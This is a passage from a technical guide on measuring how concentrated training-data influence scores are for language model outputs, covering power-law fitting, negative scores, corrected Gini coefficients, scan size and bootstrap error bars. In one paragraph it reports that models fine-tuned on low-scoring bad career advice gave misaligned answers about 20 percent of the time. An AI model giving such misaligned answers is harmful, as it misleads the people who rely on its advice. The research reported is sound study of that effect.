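Passing the test is weak evidence for a power law, however. When Clauset and colleagues tested samples of up to 100 values from log-normal and exponential distributions, the average p-value stayed above 0.1, so a typical sample would have passed as a power law. The test could reject the power law with larger samples, but the size needed depended on the distribution and the cut-off.

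The test is also least sensitive to the scores of the most influential documents. The top five of 500 documents make up only 1 percent of the cumulative curve. If the fitted curve stays the same, changing their scores can't change the distance by more than 0.01. A power law could therefore pass the test while fitting those five documents badly.

### Leaving out the log-normal

Even a good fit doesn't rule out a better one. To compare two distributions, fit both to the same scores above the same cut-off and calculate the log-likelihood ratio:

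R = [ln p₁(x₁) − ln p₂(x₁)] + … + [ln p₁(xₙ) − ln p₂(xₙ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two fitted probability densities. R is positive when the data favour the first distribution and negative when they favour the second. Dividing R by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the n differences in brackets, gives a test of whether the sign could be due to chance. If the result is between about −1.64 and 1.64, the p-value is above 0.1 and the comparison is inconclusive. A small p-value in this test means that the data favour one distribution, whereas in a goodness-of-fit test it means that the distribution fits badly.

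For the six scores of at least 5 in the running example, the log-likelihood is −19.23 for a power law and −19.82 for an exponential, so R is 0.58 in favour of the power law. Dividing R by σ√n, which is 1.47, gives 0.39 and a p-value of 0.69, so the test does not establish which distribution fits better. The four highest scores fit the exponential better, and the power law has the higher total log-likelihood only because of the two scores at the cut-off.

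Grosse and colleagues compared the power law with six alternatives: the exponential, Weibull, exponentiated Weibull, Rayleigh, Gumbel and generalised extreme value distributions. The power law fitted best for most queries. But they left out the log-normal, which is usually the hardest alternative to exclude. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 datasets that researchers had suspected of following power laws, and 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test. They could rule out the log-normal for only one dataset, which recorded the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law failed there too.

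The reason is that a log-normal behaves like a power law whose exponent changes slowly. If the logarithms of the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope of the density on logarithmic axes at a score x corresponds to a density exponent of

1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²

This exponent would be constant for a power law, but for a log-normal it rises with x, slowly if σ is large. If σ is 2, a tenfold increase in the score raises the exponent by only 0.58.

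Suppose all the scores in a scan of 5 million documents followed a log-normal distribution. A power law fitted to the top 50 would typically have a tail exponent about 12 percent higher than one fitted to the top 500. But an exponent estimated from 50 documents has a standard error of 14 percent, so this difference would usually be too small to detect.

The difference matters when someone uses the fit to predict what a much larger scan would find. If the power law fitted to those top 500 documents had a tail exponent of 2, it would predict about twice as many documents as the log-normal above 20 times the cut-off, and more than six times as many above 100 times the cut-off.

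Clauset and colleagues also recommend comparing the power law with a stretched exponential (Weibull) distribution and with a power law that has an exponential cut-off at the top. The last comparison needs a slightly different test because the pure power law is a special case of the one with the cut-off. The version with the cut-off can never fit worse, so the test is whether it fits significantly better.

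### Upper limits and narrow ranges

A power law can also fail to hold for the highest scores. On a plot of the fraction of documents above each score, the points furthest to the right then fall below the fitted line, and the estimated exponent rises as the fit is restricted to scores nearer the top. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with an exponential cut-off fit clearly better than a pure one for almost half of their 24 datasets.

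Influence has at least one upper limit. A probability can't exceed 1, so adding a document can't raise an output's log-probability by more than the output's information content. This limit is probably too high to matter for Grosse and colleagues' queries, because the scores were small compared with the outputs' information content. But it could be very low for a short answer to which the model already assigns a probability near 1. The influence formula doesn't include the limit, so some estimated scores might exceed it.

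Baró and Vives (2012), in *Analysis of power-law exponents by maximum-likelihood maps*, deal with upper limits by fitting only the data between a lower and an upper cut-off. They vary both cut-offs and map the fitted exponent by colour. A large area of one colour indicates a power law, and colour changes near an edge show where the power law stops holding.

A test of the method used artificial data with an exponent of 1.55 and an upper limit of 100 million. With a million values, ignoring the limit shrank the range of lower cut-offs that gave a stable exponent to less than a tenth of its length. A large stable area appeared on the map only with about 10,000 values or more. Setting the upper cut-off to the highest observed value worked well for samples of that size but made the exponent too low in small samples. A list of 500 scores is therefore too short for a detailed map.

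The fit may also cover too narrow a range of scores to distinguish a power law from other curves. A rank slope of −0.36 implies that the top document's score is only about 500^0.36, or 9, times that of the document ranked 500th. The ratio runs from about 7 to 11 across the group averages that Ruis and colleagues report. Many smoothly falling curves look nearly straight on logarithmic axes over such a short range, and Ruis and colleagues describe the scores as power laws because they look straight on those axes.

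Scanning more documents would not easily fix this when the tail is light. With a slope of −0.36, covering a hundredfold range of scores would take about 360,000 documents above the cut-off. That is 7 percent of a scan of 5 million, and a power law may well not hold that far down the ranking. Such a result could fairly be described as "a rank slope of about −0.36 over a ninefold range of scores", which does not imply that the slope continues beyond that range.

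### Documents that are not independent

The tests and standard errors above assume that the scores are independent, but scores for training documents often aren't. Web pages can share copied text, and several passages can come from one long article, so when one page or passage scores high for a query, the related ones probably will too.

*Testing Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, by Gerlach and Altmann (2019), shows that correlations between observations cause standard tests to overestimate how much information the data contain. The tests then reject true power laws too often and give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Gerlach and Altmann recommend thinning the data until the remaining observations are roughly independent, then testing the smaller sample.

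If the top 500 documents consisted of 100 groups of five near-identical copies, the fitted exponent would probably be about right, but its true standard error would be √5, or about 2.2, times the reported one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would also tend to be about 2.2 times as large as it would be for 500 independent documents, so a real power law could easily fail the test. If the scans for the "objective" and "water" queries contained many near-copies, that might explain their low p-values.

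Copies can also make an inconclusive comparison look decisive. In the running example, the p-value for the power law against the exponential was 0.69. If the list contained 18 copies of every score, the p-value would drop to 0.09 and the comparison would appear to favour the power law, even though the copies add no information.

Queries can also depend on one another. Ruis and colleagues used t-tests to compare the average rank slopes of reasoning and factual questions, and one of the four comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. These tests assume that the questions are independent. But for the larger model, 20 of the 40 reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line, and the same documents tended to influence many of them. Document scores had a correlation above 0.30 for 138 of the 190 pairs of these questions, and the highest correlation was 0.96. The effective number of questions is therefore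 probably smaller than the actual number, which makes the evidence for a difference weaker than the p-value alone would indicate.

For documents, the simplest remedy is to group near-copies and passages from the same source, keep one from each group at random, and refit the power law. Repeating this with different random choices shows how much the exponent depends on which ones are kept. For queries, researchers can compare averages across task types instead of treating every question as independent.

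### The dispute over how common power laws are

Network researchers have argued for years over how strictly to apply these tests. A network is called scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied similar tests to nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life, and found strong evidence of scale-free structure in only a small minority. A log-normal fitted most of the networks at least as well as a power law.

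Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2019) replied in *Scale-free networks well done* that this standard is unrealistic, because real data rarely follow an exact power law above a sharp cut-off. They use a broader definition from statistics, in which the chance of exceeding x is

L(x) × x^(−a)

where L(x) is a function that changes more and more slowly as x grows. For large x, doubling x leaves L(x) almost unchanged. The distribution can therefore deviate from a pure power law and still have a well-defined tail exponent. Using estimators designed for this definition, they concluded that scale-free networks are not nearly as rare.

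Much of the disagreement is about what "power law" means. Data can refute an exact power law, because it specifies how all scores above the cut-off are distributed. The broader definition only describes what happens as scores grow without limit, so no finite list of scores can refute it. It still excludes some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, whose exponent keeps rising as scores grow.

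Grosse and colleagues' results for the "objective" and "water" queries are not power laws under the strict standard. They could still be power laws under the broader one, with exponents that differ from those fitted to the top 500. That possibility offers little support for the claim that the "water" query has infinite variance, because whether the variance is infinite depends on the exponent far beyond the observed scores.

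For most practical purposes, it isn't necessary to decide whether the scores follow a power law or a log-normal. A developer who wants to know how much influence the top 500 documents have can add up their scores. Someone planning a slightly larger scan can use either distribution and get similar answers. The distinction matters most for claims about infinite variance, predictions far beyond the highest observed score, and theories about what process produced the scores.

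### An order for the checks

Some of these checks affect the results of others, so a sensible order is:

1. Read some of the top documents, group near-copies and note any that look spurious.
2. Plot the maximum likelihood exponent against the cut-off and look for a plateau. If there isn't one, report the top shares and stop.
3. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling groups of related documents and choosing the cut-off again each time.
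4. Run a goodness-of-fit test, fitting a new power law to every artificial list.
5. Compare the power law with a log-normal, a stretched exponential and a power law with an exponential cut-off.
6. Report the exponent with the number of documents in the fit, the ratio of the highest score to the cut-off, and any alternatives that the data did not exclude.

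## What to do when some scores are negative

The statistics in the earlier sections assume that no score is below zero, but many influence scores are. The proportion of negative scores depends on the method and the stage of training. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) estimated how much each piece of training text improved a model's predictions on separate text, and found that 16 percent of the text used in a 20,000-step run made those predictions worse. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measured whether each example moved a model towards its final parameters. At most about 1 percent of examples moved a 1.4-billion-parameter model away from those parameters in the first half of training, but 8 to 10 percent did near the end. The proportion is probably larger for a single output, because most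 documents in a scan have little to do with the output and their scores can fall on either side of zero.

Low-scoring documents can matter as much as high-scoring ones. When Paulo and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of their bad career advice, the misalignment rate changed twice as much as when they removed the highest-scoring fifth. But documents with low scores can still cause misalignment on their own. Models trained on only the lowest-scoring 5 percent of the advice gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model almost never did. A score describes the effect of adding a document to a particular training set, and in the full set these examples diluted worse ones.

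To see how negative scores affect the statistics, we can add ten documents to the running example, with scores of −20, −15, −10, −10, −10, −8, −7, −5, −3 and −2. The positive scores still add up to 100 and the negative ones add up to −90, so the net influence is 10.

### Why net shares fail

The top document's share of the net total is 400 percent, and the top ten documents' combined share is 1,000 percent. The Lorenz curve drops to −900 percent halfway across the plot, is at −300 percent just before the last document, and then jumps to 100 percent. The Gini coefficient is 13.56. The order-2 effective number is 0.03, as if influence came from a small fraction of one document. The order-1 effective number is undefined because a negative share has no logarithm.

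These values are also unstable. If the document that scores −2 had scored −7, the net would be 5, the top share 800 percent and the Gini 27.29. If it had scored −12, the net would be zero and the shares would be undefined. With any lower score, the net would be negative, so every share would change sign and the document that helps the output most would have the most negative share.

The effective number of 0.03 is the square of the net divided by the sum of the squared scores. If each score kept its size but had a random sign, this ratio would average 1. At 0.03, the scores cancel more completely than they usually would with random signs, so the net is far too small to divide by. Net shares are worth considering only when the ratio is well above 1.

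### Four ways to remove the negative scores

Researchers can drop the negative scores, set them to zero, ignore their signs, or add the same amount to every score so that the lowest becomes zero. The results differ widely:

| Treatment | Documents counted | Total | Top document's share | Gini | Order-2 effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (net shares) | 20 | 10 | 400% | 13.56 | 0.03 |
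| Drop negative scores | 10 | 100 | 40% | 0.53 | 4.39 |
| Set them to zero | 20 | 100 | 40% | 0.765 | 4.39 |
| Use absolute values | 20 | 190 | 21% | 0.44 | 10.8 |
| Shift the lowest score to zero | 20 | 410 | 14.6% | 0.33 | 14.3 |

**Dropping negative scores or setting them to zero.** Both treatments measure how concentrated influence is among the documents that made the output more likely. They differ only in whether documents with negative scores stay in the document count, which changes the Gini and any top share based on a percentage of documents. Neither depends on how negative the scores are, so both rows of the table would stay the same if the lowest score were −2,000 instead of −20.

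Discarding one end of the ranking can also discard the documents a researcher is looking for. Dagli and colleagues planted problems from a mathematics benchmark in a model's training data, then scored each planted copy with LoGRA, a faster form of influence function. For one model, 15 of the 45 copies were near the top of the ranking, 18 had scores close to zero, and 12 were near the bottom, with large negative scores. Dropping negative scores would have hidden more than a quarter of the copies.

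Those negative signs are more likely to come from estimation errors, or from differences between the planted text and the text being scored, than from any real harm. If a document's text is identical to the output, the influence formula combines a gradient with itself, and the result can't be negative. Dagli and colleagues' own method avoids the problem in language models by allowing only non-negative scores, but it then can't identify documents that work against an output.

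**Using absolute values** measures how concentrated influence is, counting both positive and negative influence. Dagli and colleagues did this for image classifiers, where their scores can be negative, by dividing each score's absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values. Both ends of the ranking were informative. For a picture of a cat, the highest-scoring training images were usually other cats, and the lowest-scoring ones were often animals a classifier might confuse with cats, such as dogs or deer.

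The disadvantage is that the total no longer corresponds to a change in the output. Adding a copy of all twenty documents in the example would change the log-probability by an estimated 10 units, not 190. A share of 21 percent also doesn't show whether the document raised or lowered the log-probability, so a report should give the sign separately.

**Shifting every score.** Adding 20 to each score in the example makes the lowest score zero and the highest 60. Min-max scaling makes the same shift and then divides by the range, but only the shift affects shares because the division cancels out.

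Nishida and colleagues used min-max scaling to compare the contributions of easy and hard text. For each interval between saved versions of a model, they scaled the contributions of 1,000 examples, then sorted the examples into five equal groups by how hard the text was to predict. In the middle of training, the hardest group's share of the scaled contributions rose from about 20 to 25 percent, while the easiest group's fell from about 20 to 15 percent.

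The scaling subtracts the lowest contribution in each interval from every example's contribution. This pulls each group's share towards 20 percent if the lowest contribution is negative and pushes the shares apart if it is positive. Some of the change in shares over time could therefore come from the scaling, but the scaling does not affect the order of the groups within an interval.

Scaling is a poor choice for measuring concentration. In the example, an added document with no influence would get a shifted score of 20 and a share of almost 5 percent. If the lowest score were −100 instead of −20, the top document's share would fall from 14.6 to 7.3 percent, though its score had not changed. If the scan also contained a million documents with scores of zero, the Gini would be below 0.0001 because their shifted scores would all be equal.

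### Corrected Gini coefficients

Economists have the same problem with households whose income is negative because they lost money on a business or an investment. *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values* (De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi, 2019) reviews the solutions economists have tried.

Negative scores pull the Lorenz curve below the horizontal axis, so the area between the curve and the diagonal can exceed the triangle under the diagonal, making the ordinary Gini greater than 1. In 1982, Chen, Tsaur and Rhai proposed a correction that keeps the result between 0 and 1 by adding the area below the axis to the triangle before dividing. Berrebi and Silber completed the formula in 1985 so that it also works when no group of the lowest scores adds up to exactly zero. In the signed example, the ordinary Gini is 13.56 and twice the area below the axis is 12.57, so the corrected Gini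 is 13.56/(1 + 12.57), or 0.999.

This correction stops distinguishing between lists when the negative scores nearly cancel the positive ones. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi, in *Inequality measures and the issue of negative income*, demonstrated this with three lists of ten incomes, each with a net total of only 0.01. The table adds the ordinary Gini for comparison:

| Incomes | Ordinary Gini | Berrebi and Silber | Raffinetti and colleagues |
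|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of −5, one of 45.01 | 4,501 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| One of −45, eight of 0, one of 45.01 | 8,101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −15, −10, −8, −7, −5, four of 0, one of 45.01 | 6,761 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

In all three lists, the running total stays below zero until it includes the richest person's income. The same is true of the signed example. De Battisti and colleagues' version of the correction for short lists gives exactly 1 in every such case.

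The last column uses a different correction, which the same researchers published in full as Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2015), *On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered*. It divides the differences between scores by the largest differences possible with the same positive and negative totals. That maximum occurs when one document has all of the positive influence, another has all of the negative influence, and the rest have none. If T₊ is the positive total and T₋ the size of the negative total, the formula is:

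G_P = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / [2(n − 1)(T₊ + T₋)]

In the signed example, the sum of the differences is 5,424 and the maximum is 2 × 19 × 190 = 7,220, so the result is 0.75. The formula uses n − 1, like the adjusted Gini in the earlier section. Using n would give 0.71.

A value of 0.75 means that the scores differ from one another by 75 percent of the maximum, not that a few documents dominate. The corrected value can rise when influence moves from higher-scoring to lower-scoring documents, which should make a measure of inequality fall. Suppose we raise every negative score in the example to zero by taking influence from the smallest positive scores first. This reduces nine of the positive scores to zero and takes 30 of the top document's 40 units, leaving it with 10 and the other nineteen documents with zero. The ordinary Gini falls from 13.56 to 0.95, while the corrected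 one rises from 0.75 to 1.

De Battisti and colleagues conclude that with negative values the Gini is "no longer a concentration measure". It measures only how much the values vary relative to their average. Measuring concentration requires a most unequal case to compare against, and with negative values there isn't one unless someone imposes limits. Without limits, a low-scoring document can always lose another point while a high-scoring one gains a point, which makes the scores more unequal without changing their total.

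Their data on Italian households' financial gains show how much the treatment of negative values matters. Between 1987 and 2014, the proportion of households with losses rose from 4.6 to 8.6 percent, and total losses rose from 8 to 59 percent of total gains. The ordinary Gini rose from 0.88 to 3.38, but with losses set to zero it rose only from 0.73 to 0.84. Setting losses to zero preserved 90 percent of the sum of differences in 1987 and 60 percent in 2014. In the signed example, setting negative scores to zero preserves 56 percent, and dropping them preserves only 20 percent.

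As a rule of thumb, De Battisti and colleagues recommend dropping negative values if they make up less than 1 percent of the data, setting them to zero if they make up between 1 and 5 percent, and using Raffinetti and colleagues' correction if they make up more than 5 percent. Many scans would exceed 5 percent. The correction is a reasonable way to compare how variable the scores are for two queries, but it can't replace a top share or an effective number.

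### Cancellation among weak documents

Grosse and colleagues discarded negative scores when they calculated the share held by the top 1 percent of passages. They call this measure "very crude" and suspect that it understates the concentration, because many of the scores may behave like steps of a random walk, raising or lowering the output's probability at random and largely cancelling out. If so, discarding the negative scores removes only the downward steps, which makes the total too large and the top share too small. They knew of no good way to correct for this.

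Suppose 100 documents each have a score of 1, and a million others have scores of 0.001 or −0.001, in equal numbers. The small positive scores add up to 500, five times as much as the 100 strong documents. The choice of total then determines the result:

| Scores counted | Total | Share held by the 100 documents | Order-2 effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 1,100 | 9% | 11,980 |
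| Positive part | 600 | 17% | 3,582 |
| Net | 100 | 100% | 99 |

Net shares work well here because the effective number based on them is 99, far above the average of 1 that random signs would give. They would also work if the small scores had random signs instead of balancing exactly. A million such scores would typically sum to about 1 or −1, so the share of the 100 strong documents would be close to 99 or 101 percent.

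The choice between 17 and 100 percent depends on whether the small scores are estimation errors or real influence. If they are errors, the strong documents account for all of the real influence, and 17 percent is badly misleading. If they are real, then going by the summed scores, removing only the half million weak positive documents would lower the output's log-probability five times as much as removing the 100 strong ones. The net share doesn't show this because an equally large group of negative documents cancels the weak positive ones. The scores from a single scan can't show which is the case, so a report should include both shares.

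### How concentrated pure noise looks

Errors make some scores larger than others, so the highest-scoring documents would have more than an equal share even if no document had any influence. A published share therefore needs a baseline for comparison.

In the simplest baseline, every score is random error drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Documents scoring more than t standard deviations above zero then account for e^(−t²/2) of the positive total. For the top 1 percent of documents with positive scores, t is 2.58 and the share is 3.6 percent.

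Real errors probably have heavier tails. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) notes that unusual passages with very large gradients can dominate influence scores, especially in language models, where a passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens. A second baseline therefore uses errors with exponentially distributed sizes.

| Top group | Share if scores are Gaussian noise | Share if scores are exponential noise | Published share |
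|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of positive documents | 3.6% | 5.6% | |
| Top 2% of positive documents | 6.7% | 9.8% | 12–52% (Grosse and colleagues) |
| Top 5% of positive documents | 14.7% | 20.0% | 20% (Ruis and colleagues) |
| Top 10% of positive documents | 25.9% | 33.0% | Up to 50% (Chen, Luo and Pan) |

Grosse and colleagues' figures, for the top 1 percent of a whole scan, are in the second row, assuming that half of the scores are positive. Their most concentrated query, at 52 percent, is far above both baselines. Their least concentrated query, at 12 percent, is only slightly above the exponential baseline, and errors with somewhat heavier tails could produce that figure.

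The 20 percent that Ruis and colleagues give as an example is exactly what exponential noise would produce, so this top share is not evidence that their rankings contain real information. The top-ranked documents are good evidence that they do. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 included at least one document that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation.

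Gaussian noise also affects the other statistics. If the scores were only Gaussian noise centered on zero, the positive scores alone would have a Gini of 0.41, and setting the negative scores to zero would raise it to 0.71. The order-2 effective number would be 64 percent of the number of documents with positive scores. A Gini of 0.7 after setting negative scores to zero is therefore not evidence of concentration.

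Estimating the method's own errors would give a better baseline. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* cites earlier research finding that attribution scores vary considerably between training runs and should be trusted only when they are consistent. Researchers who can train the model a second time could score the same documents again. Scores that consist of independent errors would change sign about half the time, while scores that reflect strong real influence should usually keep the same sign.

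A check that needs less compute uses the negative scores from the same scan. If errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and few documents actually oppose the output, the negative scores show how large the errors are. In the signed example, the most negative score is −20, so only the top document, with a score of 40, is clearly larger than the errors. This check is too strict when many documents do oppose the output, as the dogs and deer did in the image classifiers.

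### Separate statistics for each side

The simplest way to keep the signs is to report two sets of statistics. For the documents that lower the output's probability, remove the minus signs and apply the same formulas:

| | Positive scores | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | −90 |
| Top document's share | 40% | 22% |
| Gini | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Order-2 effective number | 4.39 | 7.53 |
| Tail exponent for scores of size 5 or more | 1.24 | 1.49 |

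Support for the output is more concentrated than opposition to it, which none of the single-number repairs could show. The two totals also show that most of the influence cancels, since the net of 10 is only about 5 percent of the absolute total of 190.

Ruis and colleagues examined both ends of their rankings and found similar patterns. In the larger model, for example, the top documents held a greater share of the positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, and the same was true of the bottom documents and negative influence. This symmetry may mean that documents really do have positive and negative effects of similar extent, or that much of the ranking consists of symmetric errors. Reading documents from both ends would help show which explanation is more likely.

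Tail exponents have an advantage over the other rows of the table because they don't require a total. The fit uses only the ratio of each tail score to the cut-off, so a million weak documents that cancel one another have no effect on it. In the example, the standard errors of the two exponents are about 0.5, so the difference between 1.24 and 1.49 is too small to be meaningful. With 500 documents in each tail, the standard errors would be below 0.1, and the same difference would be worth investigating.

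### The smallest removal that reverses the result

Another approach is to count how many documents one must remove to reverse the net effect. Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed this measure in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) to test whether conclusions in economics depend on a small part of the data. They found that removing one of 16,500 observations from a study of small loans in Mexico changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profits. Other results they examined held when they removed 5 or even 10 percent of the data.

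Finding the smallest set by trying every combination is impractical. A dataset of 400 points has more than a billion subsets of four, and at one second per analysis, checking them all would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead estimate each point's influence, sort the points, and remove them in order until the estimated change is large enough. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), a study of gene activity, describes removing points until the sum of their scores exceeds the original result.

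For influence scores, this means finding the smallest k for which

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > net influence

where s₁ is the highest score. In the signed example, the net is 10 and the top document scores 40. Removing that document leaves −30, so the answer is one document out of twenty. In the example with a million weak documents, the answer is 101, because removing the 100 strong ones brings the net to zero and removing one weak positive one makes it negative.

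The count depends on the size of the net as well as on how concentrated the positive scores are. If the negative scores in the signed example added up to −30 instead of −90 and the positive scores stayed the same, the net would be 70, and reversing it would require removing the top four documents. Broderick and colleagues found the same dependence in economics. A result can be sensitive to a few observations, even without extreme outliers, if the effect is small relative to the noise in the data. A low count therefore shows that the net effect is fragile, but not necessarily that a few documents dominate.

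Reversing the sign of the net also may not change what the model writes. To predict when the output would change, the scores should measure each document's effect on the gap in log-probability between the output and its closest competitor, and the removed documents' scores must add up to more than that gap. If the scores in the example measured this and the gap were 0.05 nats, or 50 units, removing the top two documents would be enough. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) gives algorithms for the equivalent problem in classifiers, which is to push a predicted probability across a threshold such as 0.5. One of them updates its estimates as the set of removed points changes.

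Updating the scores after each removal matters because the simple method assumes that scores add up. Hu and colleagues show that the simple method can fail even in linear regression and even for a single point. The influence function underestimates the effect of removing points with high leverage, so the highest-scoring point may not be the one whose removal changes the result most. Their preferred alternative removes one point, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats. It found sets with more influence in their experiments, including some with neural networks, but recalculating millions of scores after every removal would take a great deal of computation for a large language model. Finding the most influential set exactly is computationally demanding even for ordinary linear regression, as *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) explains.

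Retraining can confirm that removing a set of documents reverses a result, but if the result doesn't change, a different set of the same size might still reverse it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Removing 0.003 percent of the votes could change which model came first. The paper uses influence estimates only to choose the votes, then recalculates the ranking without them, so every reversal it reports is certain.

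Recalculating that ranking is quick, and the whole check took less than three minutes for about 50,000 votes. Retraining a language model without a few documents takes as much compute as training it the first time, so for pretraining data the count will usually remain an estimate. The count also covers only the scanned documents, and the others could make the true net total much larger or reverse its sign.

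## How scan size, duplicates and averaging change the result

Two teams can correctly score the same output of the same model and still publish very different concentration figures if one scanned more documents, left in more duplicates or averaged over more queries. This section assumes that every score is non-negative, to separate these effects from those of negative scores.

### Larger scans

The order-2 effective number, D₂, is the square of the summed scores divided by the sum of the squared scores.

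If the scores follow a power law with a tail exponent a above 2, their variance is finite, and both sums grow in proportion to the number of documents n. The numerator then grows as n² and the denominator as n, so D₂ grows in proportion to n. A scan 200 times larger gives an effective number about 200 times larger.

If a is between 1 and 2, the mean is still finite and the numerator grows as n², but a few of the highest scores make up most of the denominator. About i of the n documents score at least as high as the document at rank i, so that document's score is roughly proportional to (n/i)^(1/a) and its square to (n/i)^(2/a). Adding the squares gives n^(2/a) times the sum 1 + 2^(−2/a) + 3^(−2/a) + …, which approaches a fixed value because 2/a is above 1. D₂ therefore grows as n²/n^(2/a), or n^(2 − 2/a).

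Gabaix (2011) used this argument in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* to explain how the fortunes of single large companies can move a whole economy. The same reasoning shows that the share of a fixed number of top documents shrinks as n^(−(1 − 1/a)). A scan 200 times larger has these effects:

| Statistic | a = 3 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-2 effective number | Multiplied by 200 | Multiplied by 34 | Multiplied by 2.6 |
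| Effective number as a fraction of n | Unchanged | Divided by 5.8 | Divided by 76 |
| Share of the top 100 documents | Divided by 34 | Divided by 5.8 | Divided by 1.6 |

Dividing the effective number by n therefore makes scans of different sizes comparable only if the tail exponent a is above 2. It is unclear whether the lowest exponent reported by Grosse and colleagues meets this condition. If it means a tail exponent of 1.1, a scan 200 times larger would multiply the effective number by 2.6. If it means 2.1, the factor would be much closer to 200.

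These growth rates require only the highest scores to follow a power law, but they apply only once the scan is large enough for those scores to dominate the sum of squares. Even in a scan that large, Gabaix shows that when a is between 1 and 2, the multiplier in front of the power of n is random, because it depends on which very high scores the scan happened to include. Two scans of the same size can therefore give results that differ by a large factor, and enlarging both does not remove this difference.

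When the tail exponent a is below 1, the effective number of documents stops growing as the scan gets larger. Filiasi, Zarinelli and colleagues (2013), in *Condensation Transition in Fat-Tailed Distributions*, give the average sum of squared shares in very large samples as 1 − a. For a = 0.8, that average is 0.2, the same as for five documents with equal shares.

Top-percentage shares and the Gini behave differently. As long as the mean is finite, they approach fixed values as the scan grows, but with heavy tails they approach them slowly and from below. Taleb and Douady (2014) simulated the top 1 percent share in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, using a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1 and a true share of 65.8 percent:

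| Values in each sample | Average top 1% share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% | 16.0 points |
| 100,000 | 53.9% | 9.3 points |
| 10 million | 59.2% | 6.0 points |
| 100 million | 60.7% | 4.6 points |

A very large score adds to the total as well as to the top group, so each further unit raises the top group's share by less. The rare samples that contain such a score therefore can't raise the average share enough to offset the many samples that don't. A team that enlarged its scan from 100,000 documents to 10 million could easily conclude that influence had become more concentrated, when only the sample had changed. The bias is weak for exponents near 2, so it should matter little for exponents like those Ruis and colleagues found.

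Taleb and Douady prove that averaging the top shares of separate batches also understates the top share of the pooled data. In their simulations, the top shares of 100 batches of 100,000 values would average 53.9 percent, while the top share of the pooled 10 million would be 59.2 percent. Anyone who scores documents in batches should save each batch's scores, or at least its total and its highest scores, and compute the share once for the whole scan.

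### Error bars when tails are heavy

Error bars on a statistic usually come from the bootstrap, which resamples the data with repeats and which Clauset and colleagues recommend for power-law fits. With heavy tails, the spread across resamples can be a badly wrong estimate of the error. In the running example, the top document's score of 40 contributes 1,600 of the 2,280 in the sum of squares. About 35 percent of resamples leave that document out, and others include it two or three times. No resample can contain a score above 40, although a second scan of the same training data might.

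Athreya (1987) proved in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* that when the data have infinite variance, the bootstrap distribution of an average remains random as the sample grows instead of converging to the correct distribution. Hall (1990) showed in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* that a small number of extreme values determine the bootstrap distribution.

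Resampling becomes a problem at lighter tails for the order-2 effective number. Squaring the scores halves their tail exponent, so the squares have infinite variance whenever a is 4 or less. All of Ruis and colleagues' group averages for a are in this range, from about 2.6 to 3.1. Resampling is safer for the tail exponent, because the exponent is calculated from the logarithms of the scores, which have a light tail.

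Even a fairly light tail can cause errors. In *Asymptotic and Bootstrap Inference for Inequality and Poverty Measures*, Davidson and Flachaire (2005) simulated incomes resembling those of German households, with a tail exponent of about 4.8. They studied the Theil index T, which equals ln n minus the entropy, so the order-1 effective number is n/e^T. With 5,000 incomes, a standard test meant to reject the true value 5 percent of the time rejected it 8 percent of the time, and the simplest bootstrap was about as bad. A more refined bootstrap reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

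There are two main alternatives. The first draws only m documents for each resample, where m is a small fraction of n. *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026) recommends this for trade data with infinite variance. Effective numbers calculated this way need rescaling because they depend on the number of documents. The second resamples the observed scores below a cut-off but draws scores above it from a fitted power law, so a resample can contain scores higher than any in the scan. Davidson and Flachaire found that this gave accurate results in moderately large samples, though its accuracy depends on how well the power law fits the highest scores.

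Whether a difference in inequality is statistically significant can depend on the method used to test it. Herault and Jenkins (2025), in *Assessing the Statistical Significance of Inequality Differences*, compared four methods on British household incomes from 1977 to 2018. More of the differences between years were significant under the two methods that modelled top incomes with a Pareto distribution than under the conventional method. The fourth method splits each sample at random into a few groups and uses the spread of the groups' results. Splitting a scan's documents this way is easy and gives at least a rough idea of how much the result depends on a few documents, although each group has the biases of a smaller scan.

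### Rare documents outside the scan

A scan can also miss the most influential documents. In the earlier example, ten documents hold 5 percent of the influence each and a million others share the rest equally, so the order-2 effective number is 40. A random scan of one document in 200 would almost never give a figure near 40. It misses all ten strong documents 95 percent of the time, leaving about 5,000 equal scores and an effective number of about 5,000. If it includes exactly one of the ten, that document holds 95 percent of the scanned influence, and the effective number is 1.1.

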